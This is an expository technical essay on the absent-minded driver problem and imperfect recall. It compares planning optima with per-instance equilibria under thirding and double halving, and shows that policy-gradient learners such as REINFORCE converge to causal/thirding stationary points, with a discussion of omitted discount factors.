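# What reinforcement learners converge to under imperfect recall and duplicated decision points

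## The absent-minded driver and the two ways to judge a policy

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each available action for every observation the agent can receive. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards in it. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. An instance is one occasion on which the policy runs and chooses an action.

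Most of the theory of sequential decisions assumes perfect recall, meaning that the agent never loses information it once had. Under imperfect recall, the agent makes a later decision without remembering something it knew or did earlier. Human forgetting is hard to specify, but the limits on software are often exact. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant from keeping data about the driver. A recommendation system may run on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. Many users may run the same program at once, or someone may test a program in simulation before trusting it with the real task. The same policy can then face the same decision several times with no way to tell the occasions apart.

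One can judge a policy in such a setting before the run begins, by its average return. One can also judge it from the position of a single instance, by forming a belief about where in the run that instance falls and asking whether another choice would do better from there. The two judgements always agree under perfect recall, but they can disagree under imperfect recall, depending on what one assumes about the instance's beliefs and how much its choice affects.

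### Two exits and no memory

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and he knows he is too absent-minded to remember at one whether he has already passed the other.

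The two intersections form one information set, a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart, so it must use the same action probabilities at all of them. The driver is unusual because a single run can pass through this set twice, a feature that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. This is stronger than ordinary forgetting, because an agent that forgets an early observation has imperfect recall but may still meet each information set at most once per run. The driver can also represent an organisation whose many agents share its interests, act at different moments and follow common instructions, a reading that Piccione and Rubinstein mention from John Isbell's 1957 work.

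The driver's whole policy is one number, the probability p of continuing at an intersection. He exits at once with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected return is therefore

J(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of J is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where J = 4/3. The planning optimum, which is the policy with the highest expected return as judged before the run begins, is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3.

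Both deterministic policies do worse. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, while deciding by a fair coin flip earns 1.25 on average. To get home, the driver must continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, and since he cannot tell them apart, he can only do this by chance. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one when there is no absentmindedness. Any decision problem with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomising strictly better.

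### The driver thinks again

Suppose first that the man has no random device. At the bar he decides to continue, since always continuing yields 1 and always exiting yields 0. When he comes to an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting now has an expected payoff of ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he would get at the motel, so he wants to abandon his plan. Yet he has learned nothing (he was certain to reach an intersection), and his preferences haven't changed. If he now infers that he would have exited at the first intersection too, then this must be the first, and exiting is a mistake.

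The conflict survives when he can randomise. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection, and suppose he considers following some policy p from here on. At the first intersection that is worth 4p − 3p². At the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

and the p that maximises it is (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero if that is negative. Only α = 1 gives back the planned 2/3. But a driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so the odds are 3 to 2 and α = 3/5. Putting that into the formula gives p = 1/3. By his own lights the switch is an improvement, from 1.6 to 1.8. If he really drove by p = 1/3 at both intersections, however, he would earn J(1/3) = 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he started with.

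The driver cannot settle on 1/3 either, because the belief α = 3/5 came from the old policy. If he takes himself to be following policy q, then α = 1/(1 + q) and his best p is (4 − 3q)/6. Starting from 2/3, this takes him to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, in shrinking steps around q = 4/9, the only value that gives itself back. In the wiki article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, Yudkowsky does the same algebra and puts the return at about 1.19 (exactly 32/27). Piccione and Rubinstein describe this policy as exiting with probability 5/9 and show that it is the only "time consistent" one, meaning that no other policy for the rest of the trip looks better at any intersection. It returns a ninth less than the driver's first plan, and also less than deciding by a coin toss.

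### What an instance believes and what it can change

The 4/9 solution depends on what we assume the driver believes about where he is and what we assume changes when he changes his mind. The literature has two main candidates for each assumption.

Thirding sets the probability of being at a given decision point to the chance of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to the whole information set. For a driver with policy q, the expected number of visits is 1 + q, so the first intersection gets probability 1/(1 + q), or 3/5 at the planning optimum. Over many repeated drives, this is the share of his intersection visits that would occur at the first one.

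Double halving gives each run that reaches the information set its ordinary probability and splits that probability evenly over the run's visits. With probability 1 − q, the driver exits at the first intersection, which is then his only visit. With probability q, he continues, and each intersection gets half of that probability. The first intersection therefore gets 1 − q/2 in total, which is 2/3 at the planning optimum. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both rules, under the names consistency and Z-consistency, and had no firm view about which was right.

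The current names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. Each time she wakes, they ask her for the probability that the coin landed heads. Thirders say the answer is 1/3, because one waking in three follows heads, and halfers say it is 1/2.

The driver can evaluate a deviation from his old policy q in two ways. In a causal deviation, he supposes that his choice changes the action at this instance only, so q still governs the other intersection whatever he does now. In an evidential deviation, he supposes that his choice changes the action at every instance in the information set, because he would reason from the same evidence at each one and reach the same conclusion. The terms come from causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, and its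 rival, evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action is evidence for.

Take causal deviation with thirding. If the driver continues now and is at the first intersection, he will face the second with policy q, which is worth 4 − 3q. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second. Weighting by thirding gives

- continue: [(4 − 3q) + q·1]/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q)
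- exit: [0 + q·4]/(1 + q) = 4q/(1 + q)

and the difference is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). Below q = 2/3 he prefers to continue, above it he prefers to exit, and at exactly 2/3 both are worth 8/5 and he has no reason to change anything. Only the planning optimum passes this test. The numerator, 4 − 6q, is also the slope of J.

The calculation is shorter for evidential deviation with double halving. Every run reaches the information set, so each of the three endings keeps the probability it had at the bar, and a change to p applies at both intersections. The expected payoff at the intersection is therefore 4p(1 − p) + p². This is J(p), the function the driver maximised at the bar, so he gets the same answer, 2/3.

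The re-optimising driver of the previous section combined an evidential deviation with thirding. He let the new policy govern both intersections (if he is already at the second, his expected payoff is 4 − 3p whichever policy governed the first) but kept the thirding weights of the old policy, which led him to 4/9. Those weights need not stay fixed. In the definition of evidential deviation with double halving, the probabilities of the runs change with the new policy. A thirder who updates his weights in the same way maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and settles at √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, which is still below the optimal 2/3.

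For each combination, the table gives the value of p that the driver no longer wants to change, and J(p), the value of that policy at the outset. The entries not derived above come from direct calculation using the definitions.

| What a change of mind affects | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| This intersection only (causal) | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Both intersections (evidential), beliefs move with the new policy | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |
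| Both intersections (evidential), beliefs about place stay as they were | 4/9, worth 1.19 | 1/2, worth 1.25 |

The bottom row bears on a disagreement about how far the paradox depends on the driver's belief rule. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that it depends on the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty and disappears for halfers. Piccione and Rubinstein had remarked that the example remains paradoxical under either belief rule. Both claims can be right, because a double halver who reasons about whole runs stays at 2/3, while one who first settles where he probably is and only then optimises the rest of the trip moves to 1/2.

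### Counting each run once

A bet shows why two of these combinations recover the planning optimum and the others miss it. Piccione and Rubinstein use it as an objection to double halving. A coin decides whether the agent faces a decision once or twice, and the agent cannot tell the visits apart. At every visit someone offers a bet that pays 1.10 if the coin gave one visit and costs 1 if it gave two. An agent who always accepts gains 1.10 half the time and loses 2 half the time, so it loses 0.45 per run on average. A double halver who considers only the present bet gives each outcome of the coin probability ½, expects to gain 0.05, and accepts every time.

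The objection counts against combining double halving with causal deviations. An agent with the same beliefs who treats accepting now as accepting at every visit counts the loss as 2, gets an expected value of −0.45, and declines. A thirder who considers only the present bet gives the two-visit outcome probability 2/3, gets −0.30, and also declines. An agent can account for the extra loss in the two-visit case through either the stakes or the probabilities.

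If the number of decision points enters through both the agent's credences and the assumed effect of its policy, the agent errs in the opposite direction. When the prize rises from 1.10 to 3, accepting is worth +0.50 per run. A thirder who also assumes that accepting once means accepting at every decision point computes ⅓·3 − ⅔·2 = −⅓ and turns down a good bet. The evidential thirder on the highway makes the same mistake. He gives extra weight to the second intersection because runs that get that far contain two visits, and he also counts his new policy as taking effect at both visits.

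In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), Rachael Briggs turned this pairing into a claim about rational belief, arguing that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists should favour halving. The argument uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss when taken together, even though the bettor finds each one acceptable. On this view, what Sleeping Beauty should believe depends on how she should make decisions.

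Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential decision theorists accept a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that an action is evidence about what the agent does at decision points where it has different but "symmetric" information. An evidential deviation as defined here covers only one information set, so Conitzer's result doesn't affect the driver's calculation. But it does count against treating evidential reasoning with double halving as a complete theory of choice under imperfect recall.

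### Can the driver change his own future?

*Games and Economic Behavior* printed the driver paper in 1997 with a series of replies, several of which denied that there was any paradox. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) accepts that the considerations at the planning stage and at the intersection differ, but holds that "there is no paradox or inconsistency". As the exchange reports their argument, the driver knows that he determines the action only at the intersection where he is, and that whatever reasoning applies there must also apply at the other. He should therefore evaluate his present action while taking his behaviour elsewhere as given, and look for a policy that passes this test when he assumes that he follows it everywhere. This test is causal deviation with thirding, and 2/3 passes it. Their companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), restates the general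 point that the decision that is best at the planning stage is also best at the action stage.

Itzhak Gilboa reached the same number by replacing the driver with two agents, who are equally likely to face the first intersection and who each take the other's behaviour as given. The only symmetric equilibrium of that game is the planning optimum. The game also has an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit home, so the expected payoff is 2, which a single policy used at both intersections cannot achieve.

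In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply that these assumptions are plausible but not necessarily the only plausible ones. Aumann, Hart and Perry had written that control over a later intersection would require some mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what mysterious process makes a driver believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

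They also describe a situation in which the driver has ordinary control over his future choices. He carries a program that computes his policy at each intersection. After it has run, he can either execute its output or replace the program with one that continues with a fixed probability p* from now on. Suppose the program outputs 2/3, and the driver assumes he left it alone at any earlier intersection. With the thirding belief of 3/5, installing p* gives an expected payoff of 1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*², which is more than the 1.6 from doing nothing for every p* between 0 and 2/3. The 4/9 solution is the only one that no such replacement improves on.

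If the driver would replace the program whenever he could, finding the original in place would tell him that he is at the first intersection, and from there 2/3 is best. Joseph Halpern's reply in the same issue builds on a similar idea, that the agent replans only the first time it reaches an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who draws conclusions from his wish to change the plan should also draw them from his willingness to keep it.

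This part of the dispute seems to be more about what the driver's situation is than about how to reason in it. If his choice fixes one action, causal deviation describes him correctly. If his choice rewrites the policy for the rest of the trip, the Aumann–Hart–Perry test leaves out an option he has. Neither side disputes the arithmetic, and Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the planning optimum "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

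A separate worry about the causal test is that it doesn't single out q = 2/3. Continuing and exiting are worth the same at that probability, so the driver has no reason to depart from it, but he also has no reason to choose it over any other. Yudkowsky asks how such an analysis can output 2/3, and suggests that it needs a general rule of picking the policy under which all options look equally good. This is a fair complaint about a person deliberating at an intersection. It has less force against a process that adjusts q in small steps, since continuing looks better whenever q is below 2/3 and exiting looks better whenever q is above it.

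### How the solutions nest

The driver has one information set, and there the two sound pairings agree with the planning optimum. In larger problems, the planning optimum and the two pairings' equilibria are three distinct standards. A policy is an evidential/double-halving equilibrium if, at every information set it reaches with positive probability, no other choice of action probabilities for that whole set has a higher expected payoff under double-halving beliefs. It is a causal/thirding equilibrium if, at every such set, each action it uses maximizes expected payoff for a single visit under thirding beliefs. Both are per-instance solutions, meaning that no instance can raise its expected payoff by departing from the policy, given its beliefs about where it is.

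Every planning optimum is an evidential/double-halving equilibrium, and every such equilibrium is a causal/thirding equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues state this result and credit it to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved part of it by showing that an agent following a planning optimum cannot raise its expected payoff by changing its action at only one visit.

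The proof of the first link starts from an evidential deviation at one information set. The deviation cannot change the probability of reaching that set for the first time, because the agent has not yet acted there, and it does not affect runs that miss the set. The expected payoff under double halving therefore equals the planning return J up to a positive factor and an added constant, neither of which depends on the deviation. A policy is then in equilibrium if and only if its action probabilities at each information set maximise J with those at all other sets held fixed. Any policy that maximises J over all policies meets this condition.

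The second link depends on the coincidence noted in the driver's arithmetic, where the slope of J appeared in the numerator. Tewolde and colleagues show that it holds in general. When the probability of one action at an information set rises by a tiny amount, J changes at a rate equal to the expected number of visits to the set multiplied by the causal, thirding-weighted value of that action. Deviating at two visits at once adds only second-order terms, which are negligible for small changes. If a policy is already the best available at each information set taken separately, no small shift of probability between actions can raise J to first order, so no action it uses can have a lower causal/thirding value than another action at the same set.

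The chain also guarantees that solutions exist. J is a polynomial in the action probabilities, which range over a closed, bounded set, so J has a maximum, and a policy at that maximum meets all three standards. With several players, some kinds of equilibrium may not exist. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) add a policeman who tries to guess where the driver will leave the road, and show that the resulting game has no Nash equilibrium in which each player randomises at the moment of acting. If each player controls only the present action, as in the Aumann–Hart–Perry analysis, every finite game has an equilibrium.

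The result assumes that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, so that if the agent at one point thinks he might be at another, the reverse also holds. A driver might instead recognise the first intersection whenever he is at it, but be unsure at the second which one he has reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, relaxes the assumption in this way and constructs a case in which the planning optimum fails the action-stage test.

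Without absentmindedness, the two equilibrium notions coincide because each run visits an information set at most once. Thirding and double halving then give the same beliefs, and there is no second visit for an evidential deviation to change. In general, neither implication in the chain reverses, so a policy can earn less than the best plan even when no instance would gain by deviating from it. The driver example is too simple to show this, but it does show that an agent who counts repeated visits twice can settle on a policy, 4/9, that meets none of the conditions in the chain.

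A reinforcement learner has an update rule that raises or lowers action probabilities based on rewards. It does not start from any of these standards, holds no explicit belief about which intersection it is at, and does not compare deviations. The rule may credit a payoff to one visit or to both, and it may or may not account for the policy it is changing also acting at the other intersection. The question is whether such a rule leads the driver to 2/3, 4/9 or some other value, and which of the three standards the trained policy meets in problems where they differ.

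## Policy-gradient learners: each visit is credited, and the sum is the planning gradient

Policy-gradient methods train a policy directly. The learner runs its current policy, uses those runs to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would raise expected return, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. The simplest such method, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), brings the absent-minded driver to 2/3, the planning optimum, even though it treats each visit to an intersection as a separate decision. The same calculation works for any finite problem with imperfect recall and explains why the learner ends up at policies that pass the causal/thirding test.

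### From a run to an update

The expected return J is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's return times its probability. Only the probabilities depend on the policy, so the gradient of J (its slope with respect to each policy parameter) is the sum of each run's return times the gradient of its probability. The learner can't compute this sum directly because it has no list of every possible run. But the gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P. Substituting this turns the sum into an average, over runs the policy generates, of each run's return times the gradient of its log probability. The learner can estimate this average by sampling runs.

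The logarithm also breaks a run into separate decisions. A run's probability is a product, with one factor for each action the agent draws and one for each move the environment makes, so its logarithm is a sum. If the environment responds only to the agent's actions, and not to the policy behind them, its terms don't depend on the parameters and drop out. That leaves the score-function gradient,

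∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) ],

where R is the run's return and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t given the observation there. For each action in a run, the learner works out which change in the parameters would have made that action more likely. It adds these changes together, multiplies the total by the return, and moves a small distance in the resulting direction.

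A decision point is credited with a reward if the update uses that reward to adjust the action probability there. Basic REINFORCE credits every decision in a run with the whole return. Its update is a sum with one term per decision, so if a run passes through the same information set twice, the sum has two terms for it, and both adjust the same parameters. The update doesn't require the agent to remember anything or know where it is.

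### The driver learns

Suppose first that the parameter is p itself, the driver's probability of continuing. The slope of log p is 1/p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p). There are three possible runs.

| Run | Probability | Return | Sum of log-probability slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first intersection | 1 − p | 0 | −1/(1 − p) |
| Continue, then exit | p(1 − p) | 4 | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) |
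| Continue twice | p² | 1 | 2/p |

Multiplying across each row and adding the rows gives 0 + 4(1 − 2p) + 2p = 4 − 6p, which is the derivative of J.

We can also add up the same quantities by visit. At the first intersection, exiting contributes nothing because its return is 0. The driver continues with probability p, which cancels the slope 1/p and leaves the average return after continuing, 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. At the second intersection, the same cancellation leaves the payoff from continuing minus the payoff from exiting, 1 − 4 = −3. The driver reaches it with probability p, so this visit contributes −3p on average. The total is again 4 − 6p. The first visit always pushes p up and the second always pushes it down, and at p = 2/3 their contributions of +2 and −2 cancel.

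Learners rarely adjust a probability directly, because a step could take it below 0 or above 1. A softmax policy instead gives each action a score, which can be any real number, and makes the action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With two actions, only the difference θ between the scores matters, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the expected update to θ is p(1 − p)(4 − 6p).

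A driver who starts at p = 0.2 gets a contribution of 3.4 from the first intersection and −0.6 from the second, so p rises. By direct calculation, average updates with a step size of 1 take p to 0.28, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.55 in the first four steps, and to 0.66 after ten. The learner passes 4/9, where the re-optimising driver got stuck, because the slope of J there is still 4/3. A driver who starts at 0.9 gets contributions of 1.3 and −2.7, so p falls, to 0.84 after four steps and 0.72 after ten. This driver moves more slowly because the slope at 0.9 is half as steep as at 0.2 and because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 1. From any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, small enough steps lead to 2/3.

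These are average updates, and updates from individual runs are much noisier. At p = 2/3, a run that ends at the motel changes θ by +2/3 times the step size, and a run that gets home changes it by −4/3 times the step size. Getting home is the best outcome, but it makes exiting more likely because the run contains one continue and one exit, and a change in θ has a larger effect on the log-probability of exiting, the rarer action. Motel runs are twice as common as runs that get home, so the two changes cancel on average. The driver's policy will keep fluctuating around 2/3 unless the step size shrinks over time.

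### Why one visit at a time is enough

The driver's arithmetic is a case of the general rule from Tewolde and colleagues that connected J to causal/thirding values in the previous section. For an information set I and an action a available there, their Lemma 14 states it as

∂J/∂π(a | I) = (expected number of visits to I) × (causal/thirding value of a at I).

If the policy never reaches I, the derivative is zero.

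The partial derivative treats the probability of each action as a separate variable, ignoring that they must add up to one. If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, then J = 4ce + c². Its derivatives are 4e + 2c for continuing and 4c for exiting, or 4 − 2p and 4p when c = p and e = 1 − p. Dividing each by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, gives the causal/thirding values found earlier. Since the driver can only make one action more likely by making the other less likely, the slope of J with respect to p is the difference, 4 − 6p.

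The thirding rule divides the chance of reaching each decision point by the expected number of visits, so multiplying by that number leaves only the chance of reaching the point. Sampled runs already weight decision points by this chance, because each point appears in the data as often as the policy reaches it. The learner therefore behaves as though it had thirding beliefs, even though it doesn't form any beliefs.

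It is less obvious why the lemma can use a causal deviation, which changes one visit, when a change in the parameters affects every visit. To see why, let the driver continue with probability p₁ at the first intersection and p₂ at the second, for a return of p₁(4 − 3p₂). Start with both at ½ and raise both by a small amount ε. The return becomes

1.25 + 2.5ε − 1.5ε − 3ε².

The 2.5ε comes from changing the first intersection alone, the −1.5ε from changing the second alone, and the last term from changing both together. With ε = 0.01, the separate changes add 0.01 and their interaction subtracts only 0.0003. With ε = 0.5, which means always continuing, the separate changes add 0.5 but their interaction subtracts 0.75, so the return falls from 1.25 to 1. The causal calculation is therefore accurate for small changes but can give the wrong sign for large ones.

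The same holds in any finite game, because the terms for deviating at several visits are of order ε² or higher. In decision-theoretic terms, each training step is an evidential deviation, because the new parameters govern every visit. But the step is small, so its value is, to first order, the sum of the causal effects of deviating at each visit.

The lemma leads to Theorem 1 of Tewolde and colleagues, which states that the causal/thirding equilibria of a game are exactly the stationary points of J. A stationary point, also called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a policy at which no small permitted change raises expected return to first order. This means that at each information set, every action in use has the highest partial derivative. Dividing by the number of visits gives the equilibrium condition. For the driver, the two derivatives are equal only when the probability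 of continuing is 2/3. Always exiting is not stationary because continuing has a derivative of 4 and exiting has 0, and always continuing is not stationary because exiting has a derivative of 4 and continuing has 2. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several players, with a KKT condition at every information set given everyone's current strategies.

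The theorem identifies points where a learner could settle, but it doesn't show that a learner reaches one. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) states the standard guarantee for learners that follow unbiased estimates of a true gradient. If the objective is smooth and bounded above, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the noise is well behaved, the gradient converges to zero, and any finite parameter values the learner keeps returning to are stationary. A softmax policy with finite scores gives every action some probability, so a zero gradient means all actions at each visited information set have equal causal/thirding value. At such a limit, no instance would gain by departing from the policy on its own visit, although in larger problems another policy may still earn more.

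### Memoryless environments and updateless policies

Jessica Taylor proved part of this connection in a 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent's policy depends only on its current observation, and the expected number of steps is finite. Examples are the absent-minded driver and, if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, Newcomb's problem. Here, updateless decision theory (UDT) means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility as calculated from the start, which is the planning optimum. CDT+SIA combines causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption, which weights states as thirding does.

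Taylor considers a small change to the policy that makes action a more likely and action b less likely after some observation. To find its effect on expected utility, she adds up the difference in value between a and b over every state in the run that produces that observation. If the policy sometimes takes b when a has a higher frequency-weighted value, the change improves it, so the policy wasn't optimal. Every planning optimum therefore passes the causal/thirding test. A policy can pass the test without being optimal, for the same reason that a team can be in a Nash equilibrium, where no member gains by changing strategy alone, and still play badly.

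She makes her probabilities add up to the expected number of visits instead of to one so that the definition covers observations that never occur. This also makes her weights the same as those in Lemma 14. Her analysis assumes that the agent knows its environment, whereas earlier work on memoryless decision processes usually dealt with learning in an unknown one. With the score-function gradient, an agent can get an unbiased estimate of her sum from sampled runs, without a model of the environment.

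In the comments under the post, Caspar Oesterheld derives the matching result for evidential decision theory with double halving. A run's probability is divided among its visits, but the policy changes at all of them, so the division cancels out. Another commenter objects that splitting the probabilities and adding them back does nothing. Oesterheld agrees that the step has no mathematical purpose and only gives evidential decision theory beliefs about location. The two ways of adding up the driver's table correspond to these two accounts. Adding by row counts each run once and changes the policy at every visit, while adding by visit counts each decision as often as it occurs and changes the policy at one visit at a time.

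A third commenter asks why one should prefer the planning optimum to another policy that also endorses itself and looks better to an agent that has already made the observation. The driver has only one such self-endorsing policy, but he does show how the planning and instance perspectives can rank policies differently. Under thirding, an instance expects 1.67 from a policy of continuing with probability 0.53, and only 1.60 from the planning optimum. REINFORCE does not move towards 0.53, because it adds up contributions over all the visits in a run and never converts them into an average per visit. (Length normalisation, which divides a run's update by its length, changes this sum.)

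In a 2015 comment on IAFF-User-111's post *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Paul Christiano wrote that direct policy search seemed to be the only algorithm people used for reinforcement learning with forgetting, and that with independent episodes it is the same as UDT, "not CDT" (causal decision theory). This is correct for a search that finds the best policy overall. The contrast with CDT is too strong for a gradient learner, because its stationary points are exactly the policies that CDT with thirding endorses.

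### Rewards from before the decision

REINFORCE multiplies each action's gradient term by the return of the whole run, including rewards that arrived before the action. Most implementations instead use the reward-to-go, which counts only rewards from the decision onwards. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the learner still optimizes for the whole run rather than for a single instance.

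The action probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and the average of ∇ log π over the possible actions is therefore zero. Earlier rewards are already fixed when the agent draws an action, so multiplying ∇ log π by them still gives an average of zero. By the same argument, a learner can subtract any baseline that doesn't depend on the action without changing the expected gradient. Nota and Thomas confirm that without discounting, the update based on returns from each decision onwards is the true gradient.

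In the driver problem, all the reward comes at the end, so the full return and the reward-to-go are the same at each visit. To make them differ, suppose he receives 1 for passing the first intersection, then 3 more for exiting at the second or 0 for going on to the motel. The totals are still 0, 4 and 1. At the second visit, the full return is 1 for continuing and 4 for exiting, and the reward-to-go is 0 and 3. Continuing minus exiting is −3 in both cases, and the sum over the two visits is 4 − 6p.

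Using the reward-to-go instead of the full return does change the updates from individual runs. At p = ½, the full return updates θ by 0 when the driver gets home and by 1 when he reaches the motel, while the reward-to-go updates it by 0.5 in each case. Both average 0.25 over all runs, but the reward-to-go is less noisy here.

Changing p affects the reward for passing the first intersection, even for a driver who is now at the second. The first visit's term already includes that effect, so crediting it to the second visit as well would count it twice. Each decision gets credit only for what follows from it, and these contributions add up to the effect of changing the policy throughout the run. This argument relies on the actual rewards that followed each decision. It doesn't automatically hold for a learned critic, which replaces those rewards with an estimate based on what the agent observes.

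### When the discount goes missing

Many learners discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ for some γ between 0 and 1. If the objective is the discounted return from the start of the run, the correct gradient applies the discount twice. It discounts the rewards that follow each decision by their delay from that decision, and it multiplies the whole contribution of a decision made at step t by γᵗ. Many implementations apply the first discount but omit the γᵗ factor.

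Suppose the driver's two intersections are one step apart and his reward arrives with his last action. Both non-zero payoffs then come at the second intersection, so the discounted objective is γJ(p), which still has its maximum at 2/3. With both discounts in place, the first visit contributes γ(4 − 3p) and the second −3γp. If the learner omits the outer discount, the second contribution becomes −3p. The update then averages to zero when

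γ(4 − 3p) − 3p = 0, or p = 4γ/(3 + 3γ).

This is a direct calculation for the driver, not a published result. At γ = 0.9, he continues with probability 12/19, or about 0.632. He earns 1.330 on average, slightly less than the planning optimum's 1.333. The policy is not a causal/thirding equilibrium either, because an instance following it would value continuing at 1.68 and exiting at 1.55, and so would want to continue more often.

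The policy does pass a different per-instance test, in which each instance discounts from its own present. Home is then worth 4γ at the first intersection and 4 at the second. A thirder who values payoffs this way and changes only the present action is indifferent at exactly 4γ/(3 + 3γ). Omitting the factor therefore replaces one objective for the whole run with a separate objective for each instance, which gives full weight to that instance's immediate reward.

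At γ = ½, the formula gives 4/9, the same policy that the re-optimising driver settled on. He mistakenly double-counted his new policy's effect at the second intersection. Discounting by ½ without the outer factor creates the same two-to-one imbalance by halving the first visit's contribution and leaving the second's unchanged.

The driver's faulty update is still the gradient of some function, which for γ = 0.9 is 3.6p − 2.85p² rather than J. Nota and Thomas prove that with more parameters there may be no such function. In their example, an agent reaches a second state if it takes the right action in the first, which it does with probability x. In the second state, the right action has probability y and gives a reward of 1. The objective is proportional to xy, but the update without the outer discount uses γy as the slope in x and x as the slope in y. If these were the slopes of one function,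 the derivative of the first with respect to y would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x. Those derivatives are γ and 1, so no such function exists when γ is less than 1.

In this example both probabilities still rise towards one, so the omission does not change where the policy converges. If an agent can identify every state and has separate parameters for each, the missing factor changes how quickly the policy moves in each state, but not which action it favours there. The omission can change the favoured action when different decision points share parameters, as those in the same information set always do, because their relative weights then determine which one's gradient dominates.

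Nota and Thomas also construct an example in which all states share parameters, so the agent must use the same action probabilities in each. In the first state, the better action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. In the second, the better action gives −2 and leads to a later reward of 100, while the other gives 2 and leads to −100. With a discount factor of zero, only the first reward should count, but the update gives full weight to the immediate reward in both states. The difference between the actions' immediate rewards is twice as large in the second state, so the agent learns to avoid the better action and approaches the worst possible policy under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives. They note that longer problems can produce similar failures even with discount factors of 0.99 or higher.

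A review of eight algorithms from a popular software library, including PPO and A3C, found that all the implementations omit the outer discount. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned this. An October 2026 revision keeps the main result but limits it to the basic update, which uses runs of the current policy and exact action values. Full algorithms that reuse old data or add entropy bonuses need their own analysis.

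*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) traces the defect to not correctly accounting for how a change in policy alters which states the agent visits. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the undiscounted state distribution, which the agent's experience follows, from the discounted one, which appears only in the derivation of the gradient. According to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023), most modern methods still ignore the outer discount because this makes training more stable and reduces variance. The correct factor is awkward for long runs, since at γ = 0.99 it shrinks the update for the 500th decision to less than 1% of its undiscounted size.

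*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the faulty update as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient and shows that its bias is at most proportional to 1 − γ. A learner can therefore still converge with a suitable sequence of discount factors. The driver fits this pattern: its distance from 2/3 is 2(1 − γ)/(3 + 3γ), which is 0.035 at γ = 0.9 and 0.003 at γ = 0.99. The bound doesn't contradict the failures in longer problems, because a long run has many late visits and their excess weight can add up.

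## Where gradient learners stop short of the planning optimum

Gradient learning takes the driver to the planning optimum because his problem has only one stationary point. On the same road with different payoffs, it can take him elsewhere. Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second exit pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The expected return is now

J(p) = 1·(1 − p) + 0·p(1 − p) + 2·p² = 1 − p + 2p².

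The best plan is to always continue, which earns 2. But the slope of J is 4p − 1, which is negative below p = 1/4 and positive above it. Small average updates therefore take a learner that starts below 1/4 down to always exiting, which earns 1, and one that starts above 1/4 up to always continuing.

Both end points and p = 1/4 are stationary. At p = 1/4, continuing and exiting have the same causal/thirding value, so the policy passes the causal/thirding test even though its return of 7/8 is the lowest possible. A learner is unlikely to stay at 1/4, because later updates amplify any small move away from it.

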